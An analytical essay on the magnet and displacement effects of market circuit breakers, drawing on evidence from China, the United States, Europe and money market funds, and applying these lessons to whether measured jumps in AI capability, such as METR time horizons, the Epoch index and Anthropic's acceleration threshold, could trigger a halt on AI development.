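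These results depend heavily on the assumption that the price could fall any distance while the market is shut, which makes even a small loan too dangerous to keep. The draft also includes a version in which the fall is limited, so investors can keep some of their loans. In that version, the halt still lowers prices and increases volatility when the optimists start with 30 or 60 percent of all wealth, but it raises prices and reduces volatility when they start with 90 percent, as in the main example. This result is awkward for the draft, which also reports that halts amplify volatility most when the pessimists own little.

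The model also closes the market for the rest of the day. The pull toward a halt weakens as the closure gets shorter, so the figures apply better to a rule that ends the day's trading than to a 15-minute pause.

According to Chen and colleagues, the rule can leave people better or worse off, depending on which of two motives for trading matters more. Some people trade to share risk, for instance by selling shares to someone who can better afford a loss, and a closure prevents these useful trades. Others trade on mistaken beliefs, and a closure stops them from losing more money. This protection is slight in the draft's main example, where the optimists, who are right, end the day with 90.36 percent of the wealth on average, compared with 90.43 percent without the rule.

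### The test on American futures

The model is easier to test because its effects should appear whenever the market gets close to a threshold, even if no halt follows. Vereckey describes the test in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, written for MIT's business school. Chen and colleagues used transaction records for E-mini S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. Volatility rose as the market approached the threshold, and it rose faster the closer the market got. Sharp moves also became more likely to be downward, and trading volume increased.

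All of this agrees with the model. But a market close to its lower threshold has just had a large fall, and large falls tend to make markets volatile whatever the rules are. A better test would compare falls under a halt rule with similar falls without one. China's experience allows a comparison like this, although on a very small scale.

### Four days in China

China adopted its circuit breaker after the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45 percent between June and August 2015. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) consulted the public on the rule in September, announced the final version on 4 December and brought it into force on 1 January 2016. A 5 percent move in the index from the previous day's close, up or down, would stop trading in shares and index futures for 15 minutes. A 7 percent move would end trading for the day.

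The first trading day under the rule was Monday, 4 January. Jian and colleagues report that the index was down 5 percent at 1:12 pm, soon after the lunch break. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the fall reached 7 percent in less than seven minutes. The market closed at 1:33.

On Thursday, 7 January, the index reached the 5 percent threshold at 9:42 am, 12 minutes after the opening. The German broadcaster DW reported that when the market reopened, the loss reached 7 percent within one minute. Investors could trade for only 13 minutes that day. The CSRC suspended the rule that evening. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) called it the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's markets.

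The CSRC's spokesman, Deng Ge, denied that the rule was the main reason for the slump but conceded that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect". Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reported that analysts and investors thought the thresholds were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only 2 percentage points would stop trading until the next day. In the United States the gap between the first two thresholds is 6 points, and the second halt also lasts only 15 minutes.

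Deng's denial is at least partly plausible. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from a research institute of the Bank of Finland, put the losses since the end of December at 12 percent in Shanghai and 15 percent in Shenzhen. But Hong Kong, where the mainland rule did not apply, had also lost 7 percent. Alarm about the mainland closures may have caused some of Hong Kong's loss, but the loss suggests that investors had other reasons to sell.

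### What the Chinese data show

Jian and colleagues compared index futures during the four days with the ten trading days before them, looking for three signs of a pull as the index neared the 5 percent threshold. They found that jumps, meaning price moves too sudden to fit the volatility of the preceding hour, became more likely. The chance that the price would fall in the next minute stayed around 50 percent, even very close to the threshold, and ordinary volatility did not rise significantly.

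The main CSI 300 futures contract had 13 detected jumps in 2,700 minutes of trading in the ten days before the rule. Under the rule it had 10 in 624 minutes, more than three times the rate, and the average jump was more than twice as large. Each percentage point by which the index came closer to the threshold raised the chance of a jump in a given minute by about 1.2 percentage points, a big increase given that the average chance was only 1.6 percent. In a period without the rule when the index fell far enough that it would have set off a halt, distance to the hypothetical threshold made no significant difference.

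That last comparison is the study's best evidence that the rule itself mattered, because it separates the effect of a threshold from the effect of a fall. But ten jumps in four days are too few for a precise estimate, and the result was not statistically significant for one of the three futures contracts.

Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, had much more data, with over 30 million observations of individual shares, but all of it came from the same two bad days. Unlike Jian and colleagues, they found that prices tended to fall further as the market approached its thresholds. The effect was stronger for shares that were riskier, less liquid or attracted the most attention. The closure for the rest of the day also had a stronger effect than the 15-minute halt, as one would expect if people fear being locked in.

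Chinese shares also had their own daily price limits, usually 10 percent up or down. In *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, Wong, Kong and Li (2020) studied a small group of shares that rose to their upper limits while the rest of the market collapsed. By one of their measures, the pull of a share's upper limit grew sixfold when the market index came within 3 percent of the threshold for a trading halt. Buyers may have hurried because the market might close before they could get the shares. If so, a limit on one quantity can strengthen the rush toward a limit on another.

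The sixfold figure calls for caution because it applies to a few unusual shares and to only one of several measures. It also doesn't fit the model of Chen and colleagues, in which an upper threshold makes the price less likely to rise that far. Something other than a fear of being unable to sell must explain it. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* describes one possible cause, a strategy in which speculators push a share up to its limit and sell it the next day for a profit.

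### When traders hold back

In March 2020, American traders seem to have behaved contrary to the magnet effect. The World Federation of Exchanges examined trading just before the four market-wide halts and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive orders. Waiting may have made sense, because a 15-minute halt ends in an auction, and a trader who expects a better price there loses little by holding off. Traders in Tokyo also seem to have held back orders when they expected a delayed opening.

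This evidence comes from the exchanges' own industry group, but the timing of the halts is a bigger problem. Three of the four came within six minutes of the opening, which left almost no time for a rush to develop. 18 March was the only day when traders could watch the index approach the threshold for hours.

Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine halts in six countries during the same month. Prices accelerated toward the limit, but trading volume fell in most cases. Wong (2008) had found a similar pattern in individual shares. As prices neared their lower limits, volume dropped, trades got smaller and bid-ask spreads widened.

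If sellers were rushing to get out, volume should rise, as it did in the American futures and in China. Falling volume suggests that buyers were leaving instead. Traders don't want to buy a share they may soon be unable to sell, and when few buyers remain, even a modest sale moves the price a long way. Both behaviors bring the halt closer, but a study that looks only for hurried selling would miss the withdrawal of buyers.

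*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found that research results were inconsistent. Market-wide halts are so rare that most researchers have studied limits on single shares or futures, where the rules differ between exchanges. Many early studies used daily prices, which can't show what happened in the last minutes before a limit. Results can differ even within the same market and month. According to Subrahmanyam, a study of American index futures in October 1989 found some evidence of a magnet effect before one price limit and a calming effect before another.

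The evidence that the prospect of a halt speeds up a fall is clearest where the thresholds were tight and the closure was long, as in China. It is much weaker for a 15-minute halt at a distant threshold.

### Gates on money market funds

Money market funds offer a clearer example. They pool investors' cash and lend it for short periods, and investors expect to be able to withdraw at any time. Prime funds lend mainly to banks and companies. Under American rules adopted in 2014, a prime fund could restrict withdrawals once its weekly liquid assets, roughly what it could turn into cash within a week, fell below 30 percent of its total assets. It could charge a withdrawal fee of up to 2 percent or impose a gate, suspending withdrawals for up to ten business days. The rules were meant to stop runs, in which investors withdraw because they expect others to do so.

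In March 2020 investors pulled large sums out of prime money market funds. *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li, Macchiavelli and Zhou, 2021) found that investors ran faster from funds whose liquid assets were closer to 30 percent, the level below which a fund could put up a gate to halt withdrawals. Every withdrawal used up liquid assets and made a gate more likely for the investors who remained. No fund put up a gate, so the possibility alone seems to have been enough to speed up the run. The run eased after the Federal Reserve set up a lending program to support the funds.

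This comparison has an advantage over the stock market studies because many funds went through the same crisis at different distances from the threshold, though a fund with few liquid assets is a riskier place for money even without a gate. Still, it shows that the problem is not limited to share prices. It could arise wherever people can see a limit coming and act before it applies. An AI developer, for example, might hurry to start a training run.

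In 2023 the SEC removed the gates from the rule, ended the link between fees and the 30 percent level, and required funds to hold more liquid assets. Institutional prime funds must now generally charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5 percent of their assets in a day. The trigger is now the speed of withdrawals instead of a level that investors could watch as it fell over several days. Investors may still try to get out before a day on which they expect a fee, but they no longer risk being locked in for two weeks.

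### Designing a weaker magnet

The simplest remedy is to set a wider threshold. In Vereckey's article, Chen recommends setting it in proportion to the market's normal volatility. By that standard, China's band should have been wider than the one in the United States, but it was narrower. A regulator who relies on past data can easily set the band too narrow, because prices from before the rule show how often the market used to fall by 5 percent but not the extra falls that the rule itself may cause. In the model by Chen and colleagues, this error is greatest for tight thresholds.

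A shorter halt should also help, because being caught in one does less harm. A wide gap between successive thresholds should help too, so that a market reopening after one halt isn't already close to triggering the next. An auction should help more, because people can still trade at intervals. Subrahmanyam mentions batching orders in this way as an alternative to a complete stop, but doubts that it would solve the problem when panicking small investors all want to sell.

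Subrahmanyam prefers halts that officials call at their discretion and use rarely. Traders can't rush to sell before prices reach a threshold if they don't know where it is. Officials can also consider why prices are falling, which a price trigger can't do. But investors may distrust a power that officials could use arbitrarily. Frankfurt's secret thresholds for single shares keep some of the uncertainty without leaving each decision to an official, though the secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the exchange has chosen them well.

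Another possibility is to base the trigger on something other than price. *Price dynamics with circuit breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2024) models a market in which investors' expectations of a halt feed back into the price. When the halt is triggered at a set price level, the price is drawn toward that level and becomes more volatile on the way. Volatility increases less when the halt is triggered at a set level of volatility instead.

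Intuitively, a trigger set at a 7 percent fall since yesterday gives sellers a reason to hurry, because every loss brings a halt closer, even in an orderly market, and waiting doesn't move the threshold away. With a volatility trigger, a slow decline doesn't bring a halt closer, so it gives nobody a reason to hurry. The moving price bands for single American shares should have a similar advantage, since a seller who waits gets more room to sell at a lower price.

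A volatility trigger has drawbacks too. A long, steady fall would never set it off, which is a defect if the harm comes from the size of the loss. Hurried selling also raises volatility, so traders who feared a halt could still cause one. The result of Lera and colleagues is theoretical, and they describe it as a first step toward a better design. Chen suggests that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on the price alone. He saw no obvious signs of it as the S&P 500 approached its threshold in March 2020, so he thinks the halts might have been unnecessary.

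## Do halts move the trouble somewhere else?

Someone who still wants to sell during a halt can wait until trading resumes, use another exchange that is still open, or sell a similar asset. This displacement has been smaller in stock markets than critics feared, mainly because the alternatives are often poor.

### To the next day

Daily price limits are a good place to check whether halts push trouble to a later time, because they last until the evening and shares hit them often. On the Tokyo exchange, a share may not trade more than a set number of yen above or below its previous close, though trading continues within that range. Suppose the limit is 100 yen and a share closes at 500 yen, but overnight news makes it worth only 350. It can fall only to 400 the next day, so it has to fall another 50 yen the day after, a large move even if there is no further news.

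Kim and Rhee (1997), in *Price Limit Performance*, found this kind of carry-over in Tokyo between 1989 and 1992. Shares that hit a price limit were more volatile over the following days than shares that moved at least 80 percent of the way to a limit without reaching it. Kim and Rhee also concluded that limits delayed prices in reaching their proper level and interfered with trading.

Deb, Kalev and Marisetty (2017), in *Price limits and volatility*, argued that shares that hit limits already differed from shares that only came close. In the standard statistical model of volatility, a fixed fraction of any excess over the normal level carries over from one day to the next. *Volatility and Daily Price Limits*, apparently an earlier draft of the same study, put that fraction above 0.95 for shares that hit limits often and at about 0.86 for those that only came close. At those rates, half the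 excess is gone after about 14 days for the frequent hitters and about five for the others. Shares that hit limits would therefore have stayed volatile for longer even if Tokyo had had no limits.

To correct for this, Deb and colleagues used each company's size, trading volume, riskiness and other such traits to estimate how likely its share was to hit a limit. They then paired each share that hit a limit with a similar one that came close on the same day. The data cover 6,176 limit hits by 1,048 companies from 2001 to 2005.

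The carry-over almost disappeared after falls but remained after rises, when shares that had hit the upper limit were more volatile than the 80 percent group for five days. The draft also splits volatility into a lasting part, which follows slow changes in how risky a share is, and a short-lived part. The short-lived part mostly did not carry over after rises or falls. The lasting part carried over after rises and stayed higher than in the 90 percent group for six days. This fits the distinction between a temporary shortage of buyers and real news.

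These results could be wrong in either direction. The pairing accounts for the kind of company but not for the size of that day's news, which was probably bigger for a share that hit its limit than for one that stopped short. This makes limits look worse than they are. But the study also leaves out shares that hit a limit on several days in a row, which are the cases where the move most clearly spilled into the next day. The finding that falls did not carry over may therefore apply only to falls not much larger than a single day's limit.

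Kim later reported benefits from price limits too. *Reconsidering Price Limit Effectiveness* (Kim, Liu and Yang, 2013) compared periods with and without limits in China and found that limits helped prices settle and reduced temporary volatility.

A halt that ends the day can also leave fewer buyers for the next morning. Guillaumie and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which Goldstein and Kavajecz examined the New York Stock Exchange after it closed early on 27 October 1997. Many standing orders expired that evening and traders were unwilling to enter them again, so there were fewer orders in the market on the 28th.

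### To another exchange

Subrahmanyam's 1994 paper also considers a large "dominant" market and a smaller "satellite" market. A halt in this model stops trading on both, but traders still move to the satellite beforehand, presumably because their trades there are less likely to trigger the halt. Volatility and ease of trading both fall on the dominant market and rise on the satellite. In the review for the British government, Subrahmanyam concludes more broadly that if price moves in one market trigger the halt, investors will move their trades to substitute markets, and the volatility will move there too.

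Europe is a good place to test whether halts move trouble elsewhere, because many shares trade on several exchanges and each exchange sets its own halts. Guillaumie and colleagues, writing for the EU's market regulator, followed 10,000 instruments from April to December 2016, counting a share once for every exchange it traded on. They found 8,896 halts and checked what happened to each halted share on the exchanges that stayed open.

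When the main exchange halted a share, trading on the smaller exchanges nearly stopped. The bid-ask spread there widened from 0.4 to 1.1 percent of the share price, and traders canceled more than twice as many orders as they placed. Volatility fell by 70 percent, mainly because there was so little trading. Guillaumie and colleagues call this a "hidden" circuit breaker, since traders could keep trading but mostly waited for the main exchange to set a new price.

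Orders did move in the opposite case, when a smaller exchange halted a share. New orders on the main exchange rose by 28 percent, then fell by half once the smaller exchange reopened. This did no visible harm. Spreads on the main exchange stayed the same, and volatility rose slightly during the halt, then dropped just below its earlier level.

Smaller exchanges largely take their prices from the main one. While it is shut, anyone trading elsewhere has to guess at the right price, and buyers want a discount for the risk. At a spread of 1.1 percent, a seller gets about 0.55 percent less than the middle price. Few people would accept that loss to avoid a halt, since halts on most of the exchanges lasted about four minutes on average. If the main exchange closed for a whole day, more people probably would.

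Other studies mostly agree. Guillaumie and colleagues report that Gomber and colleagues (2012), who studied halts on a share's home exchange in Germany, found that trading conditions on the satellite market got worse during the halt and recovered only when the home exchange resumed. But American traders sometimes carried on elsewhere when openings on the New York Stock Exchange were delayed. Chakrabarty and colleagues (2011) examined such delays between 2002 and 2005 and found that trades on other venues revealed a significant amount about where the price was heading.

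The European evidence is weakest for the most turbulent moments. Guillaumie and colleagues dropped any halt that came within ten minutes of another on the same share, or near the opening or close, to get clean comparisons. On 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the EU, 658 of 1,250 halts were within ten minutes of another. Guillaumie and colleagues also warn that the pattern depends on one exchange leading on price. If a main exchange lost that position, selling could spread from venue to venue and trigger a halt on each.

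### To other assets

A fund that needs cash and cannot sell a halted share may sell a different one. Other investors may trade similar shares to protect themselves against price moves when the halted share reopens. But a halt can steady the prices of other shares, because trading computers that react to every price no longer receive erratic prices from the halted share.

In *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers* (Bank of England, 2018), Brugler, Linton and colleagues tested which effect was stronger on the London Stock Exchange. The data cover July and August 2011, the same months as Brugler and Linton's 2014 study. They compared 169 halts with 135 near-halts, in which a share came within one percentage point of its threshold but did not cross it in the next 15 minutes. They matched each halt with the five near-halts closest in date and time of day, then looked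 at how all the other shares, about 600 of them, traded over the next 15 minutes.

Leaving out the share that set off the event avoids a selection bias. An event counts as a near-halt only if the share's price steadies before crossing the threshold, so comparing halted shares directly with near-halted ones would make halts look harmful. Brugler and colleagues showed this with a made-up 7 percent threshold that had no effect on trading. Shares that crossed it were still more volatile afterward than shares that stopped just short.

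After a real halt, the other shares were about 7 percent less volatile than after a near-halt, and their spreads were about 1 percent narrower. The paper describes the drop in volatility as half a standard deviation, apparently because it divides an effect measured in logarithms by the standard deviation of the ordinary figures. With logarithms in both places, the drop is about a seventh of a standard deviation. This drop is only just statistically significant by the usual test, and the other shares were already about 3 percent less volatile in the 15 minutes before a halt than before a near-halt. I think the result is fair evidence that halts did not move trouble to other shares in London that summer, but weak evidence that they prevented it.

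Brugler and colleagues point to evidence against their own result. In a 2016 study of single-share pauses in the United States, Cui and Gozluklu found large price moves and heavy trading in other shares. Some market commentators also say that overnight halts in American share futures added to the turbulence of 24 August 2015 by leaving investors unsure where shares would open. The London data contain no market-wide stress that severe.

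Guillaumie and colleagues give an example of trading shifting between two companies. On 22 November 2016, a false report about the earnings of the French construction company Vinci sent its shares down 19 percent in seven minutes. The Paris exchange halted them three times between 3:10 and 3:23 pm as they fell and recovered. The report did not concern Eiffage, a rival builder, but Eiffage's shares lost about 3 percent, and trading in them picked up while Vinci was halted. Guillaumie and colleagues suspect that speculators were using Eiffage to bet on Vinci's reopening price. Some investors may also have thought that bad news for one builder was bad news for another.

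*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (2025) examined spillovers between Chinese A shares, which trade in yuan, and B shares, which trade in foreign currency, during the failed halts of January 2016. Wang, Kim and colleagues concluded that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility and speculation. The evidence comes from only two days, and bad news about the Chinese economy would have hit both classes anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble the halts moved from one class to the other.

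### Stopping related markets together

The usual remedy is to halt close substitutes at the same time. Before the pandemic, the American rules did this only partly. Shares stopped trading after a 7 percent fall, but S&P 500 futures could not trade more than 5 percent down overnight. The futures reached that limit before the stock market opened on 9, 12 and 16 March 2020, so their prices could no longer show how far investors expected shares to fall.

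A fund that tracks the same index had no such limit and kept trading. On those three mornings, its price moved over a range of about 8 to 10 percent before 9:30, according to figures from the MWCB Working Group. Trading in the fund was much heavier than usual, but that was also true on other turbulent mornings that spring, so the volume does not show that traders had moved over from futures. It seems clear that the 5 percent limit kept futures prices from reflecting part of the fall, which was still visible in the fund's price.

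On 12 October 2020, CME changed its overnight limit to 7 percent, the same as the first threshold for shares. It acted on the advice of a task force of exchanges, regulators and trading firms. The exchanges could have lowered the threshold for shares to 5 percent instead, but the working group opposed this because earlier thresholds had proved too tight.

CME also changed how futures restart. When shares halt for 15 minutes, futures now resume after ten, so the auctions that reopen shares have a recent price to work from. Good coordination may therefore mean reopening markets at different times, starting with those that help others find a price.

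Exchanges also have to coordinate how they treat trades that go through after a halt begins. In March 2020 the options exchanges stopped trading in about 900,000 options series when shares halted, and canceled about 5,000 trades reported after the halts began. CME canceled none of the futures trades made during the minute or so it took to stop trading by hand.

Guillaumie and colleagues cite a 2016 survey of 15 operators that ran both share and derivatives markets, of which only six coordinated their halts. Critics of coordination say that reopening several markets at the same time is technically difficult, and that each exchange needs a rule suited to the shares it trades.

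### The perimeter condition

A limit displaces activity when there is a close substitute that the limit does not cover. A substitute is close if it does the same job for the same person, with little extra expense or effort, while the limit applies. Europe's smaller exchanges were open when the main one halted a share, but they were not a close substitute because they had no reliable price of their own. When a smaller exchange halted a share, orders moved to the main exchange, which was a close substitute. Shares in Eiffage were a poor substitute for shares in Vinci, though good enough for a few speculators.

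Even a halt coordinated perfectly across all exchanges can postpone selling, because patient sellers can wait until tomorrow. Someone who needs cash by the evening cannot wait, and is more likely to look for another market or another asset to sell.

Whether people have a close substitute also depends on how long the limit lasts. Nobody sets up a new trading venue to get around a four-minute halt, but a limit that lasts for months gives people time to find or build alternatives. This matters for AI because a limit there might last that long and not cover rival countries.

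A halt that covers more markets also has drawbacks. If one trigger stops shares, options and futures together, an error in that trigger stops all three, and investors have nowhere to hedge against further losses.

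## Could a jump in AI capability trigger a halt?

A trading halt depends on a price that everyone can see. AI capability has no price, so a halt on fast progress would need another measure. The candidates are an index that combines many public tests, an estimate of the length of tasks a model can complete, and the indices that AI companies compute for their own unreleased models.

### Many tests on one scale

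Researchers measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. A single benchmark would make a poor trigger because its scores have little room to rise once the best models get nearly everything right. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate in this way within one to three years.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by linking benchmarks together. Suppose an old model and a newer one have both taken an easy test, and the newer one and the latest one have both taken a hard test. The oldest and latest models have no test in common, but the one in between connects them, so all three can go on one scale. Epoch AI does this with 41 benchmarks. Write C for a model's ability, D for a benchmark's difficulty and a for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The model's expected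 score is then

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch chooses the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores. In its data, GPT-5 nano has an index value of 138.8 and solved 8 percent of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 mini, about three points higher on the index, solved 19 percent.

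The index changes when Epoch has results for a new model. Epoch's overview gives no schedule for updates and no margin of error. Because Epoch fits all the values together, adding a benchmark can also shift the scores of models it rated long ago. Stock exchanges don't have this problem because past closing prices don't change.

### The length of a task

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent is expected to complete in half its attempts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

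To find it, METR fits a curve through the successes and failures. With t for the human time, h for the horizon and β for the steepness of the curve, it has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

For example, if h is four hours and β is 1, the agent should complete 80 percent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks.

Each evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, because runs break and people have to check whether the agent cheated. From March 2025 to May 2026, METR added new models to its chart 15 times, at intervals from one day to ten weeks. It skipped some important models for lack of staff. In March 2026 it corrected a calculation error that had affected its published figures. If halts had depended on those figures, the correction alone could have started or ended one.

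The error bars are widest for the best models. After METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or longer. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for most of the rest. With the larger set, the top of the error range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved some of the hardest tasks, and its range ran from 5 to 66 hours, the newsletter Understanding AI reported. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

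A March analysis by METR (2026) found that the choice of tasks alone often puts the horizon estimate off by a factor of two in either direction. If the horizon doubles every four months, that amounts to four months of progress either way. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which meant the chart could no longer accurately measure the models that a halt would be meant for.

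### The indices companies keep

AI companies can measure models that outsiders have never seen. Anthropic, for example, computes its own version of the Epoch index, called AECI, which includes internal models. It can update AECI at any time, but outsiders learn the values only when the company shares them.

The best outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could have helped competitors.

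The remaining figures show how uncertain an index can be even with this kind of access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

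The data show fairly clearly that Anthropic's progress sped up, but they can't show whether it sped up by more than a particular multiple, such as two. A trigger can't work without that information.

The estimate also came late. METR dates the faster pace from about October 2025 and published its finding in November 2026. Estimates had been climbing in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, follows them from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, through 1.7 in a later document to METR's 1.9. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors, which then do the same.)

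### Thresholds companies have already written

Most large AI companies publish a safety framework, a policy on which tests they run and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. The first frameworks tied the timing of tests to effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Doubling both the computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms quadruples effective compute. In 2023, Anthropic's policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI's called for them after every doubling. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase.

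These rules require tests after a set amount of progress, much as a car is due for service every 10,000 miles. Faster progress brings the tests sooner but doesn't trigger a slowdown, because reaching that threshold only obliges the company to run them. Under some of the frameworks, a dangerous result could lead to a pause, but that depended on what the model could do, not how quickly it had learned to do it.

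OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 came much closer to a circuit breaker for research. One way to reach its highest level for AI self-improvement was a "generational" advance, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace had to last several months. OpenAI then had to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. No other framework so plainly combined a measured quantity, a window, a threshold, a halt and a restart rule. But three months at five times the 2024 pace is 15 months of progress, so most of what the rule was meant to prevent could happen before it applied. An acceleration as large as the one METR found at Anthropic would fall far short of the fivefold threshold.

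Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework had a level for models that had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. For models that reached it, the framework called for tighter security and a written case that the model was safe to use, but not an automatic halt.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, set a rule for halting development based on how capable a model is. In the version that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined, staff must alert the board once a model passes set benchmark scores, and the company then starts testing for dangerous abilities. If those tests aren't ready, Magic halts further development until they are. The rule doesn't depend on how fast capabilities improve, but it may be easier to follow than a speed limit because everyone can tell whether a test exists.

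*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in Anthropic's current policy, which took effect in July 2026. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI doing the research rather than to more computing power. In February, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The threshold therefore seems to identify a jump in progress without requiring a halt.

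Even as an alarm, the threshold has been hard to read. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document was less sure. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. In early November Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did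 not take part in this project or see the redacted evidence, judged only from METR's published report and the text of the policy that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

These readings are fairly close. They differ on whether a number with an error of perhaps half a point either way is above or below 2. The company that would face the consequences of crossing 2 made the official judgment, whereas a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 requires no interpretation.

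### Twice as fast, for what reason?

Doubling the pace of AI progress might take a much larger speedup in researchers' work, by Cotra's arithmetic. A model's ability grows with computing power and with better software. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better software needs both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments also keeps growing at its old rate, researchers' work has to grow by the square of the software speedup, or about four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra's rough guess for the speedup of Anthropic's researchers is therefore about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that staff informally report.

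Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of this is due to AI. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

In this model, doubling progress would take about 3.5 times as much labor with computing power unchanged, or twice as much of both labor and research computing power. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50 percent after counting the extra computing power separately.

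The disagreement matters for a brake because the two causes behave differently. Computing power can't multiply overnight because it has to be bought and installed, whereas an acceleration caused by AI could speed itself up further. Unlike a price trigger, Anthropic's threshold takes the cause into account, but that makes the rule depend on a judgment that experts with inside access can make only roughly. METR (2026) had already criticized the company on this point in May, finding that Anthropic's February case on the risks of automated research rested partly on a staff survey too small and too loosely worded to show much.

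### A hypothetical trigger

In this invented example, a regulator watches an AI capability index that normally rises 1.25 points a month. Each score has a standard error of 2 points, so about one score in three misses the true value by more than 2 points. The regulator halts development if the latest score is at least 7.5 points above the score from three months earlier, which is twice the normal rise of 3.75.

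Both scores contain errors, so the error in the difference is larger than in either one:

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83

If nothing has changed, a false alarm needs 3.75 extra points from error alone. That is 3.75 ÷ 2.83, or about 1.33 standard errors, which happens about 9 percent of the time. With four comparisons a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.908⁴ ≈ 0.32

or about one in three. The regulator would stop the industry for nothing about once every three years. American market-wide trading halts, justified or not, have been rarer than that.

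If progress doubles, the expected rise is exactly 7.5 points, the same as the threshold, so each comparison has a half chance of detecting the doubling because of measurement error. If the doubling lasts, repeated comparisons would probably detect it within about six months, but by then AI would have made a normal year's worth of progress.

A longer window helps because real progress adds up while the measurement error stays the same size. The table shows the odds for a single comparison, assuming a true doubling has lasted the whole window.

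| Window | Rise that sets off the halt | False alarm | True doubling caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.5 points (2 times trend) | 9% | 50% |
| 3 months | 5.6 points (1.5 times trend) | 25% | 75% |
| 6 months | 11.25 points (1.5 times trend) | 9% | 91% |
| 12 months | 30 points (2 times trend) | almost 0 | 50% |
| 12 months | 22.5 points (1.5 times trend) | 0.4% | 99.6% |

In the last row, the regulator could act with confidence, but only after a year, about as long as METR's estimate for Anthropic took. A year at double speed adds 30 points, as much as two ordinary years.

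The standard error of 2 may be too large for some comparisons, because when two models take the same tests, flaws in the tests affect both scores and partly cancel. Less of the error cancels when saturated benchmarks are replaced between the two scores, which happens often with fast-improving models.

The baseline also matters. If the regulator keeps updating it, a lasting acceleration becomes the new trend, just as the moving price bands for American shares follow a slow decline. A fixed baseline, like the one in Anthropic's policy, avoids this. But if progress stays at double speed, the trigger stays active, and a halt tied to it could be permanent.

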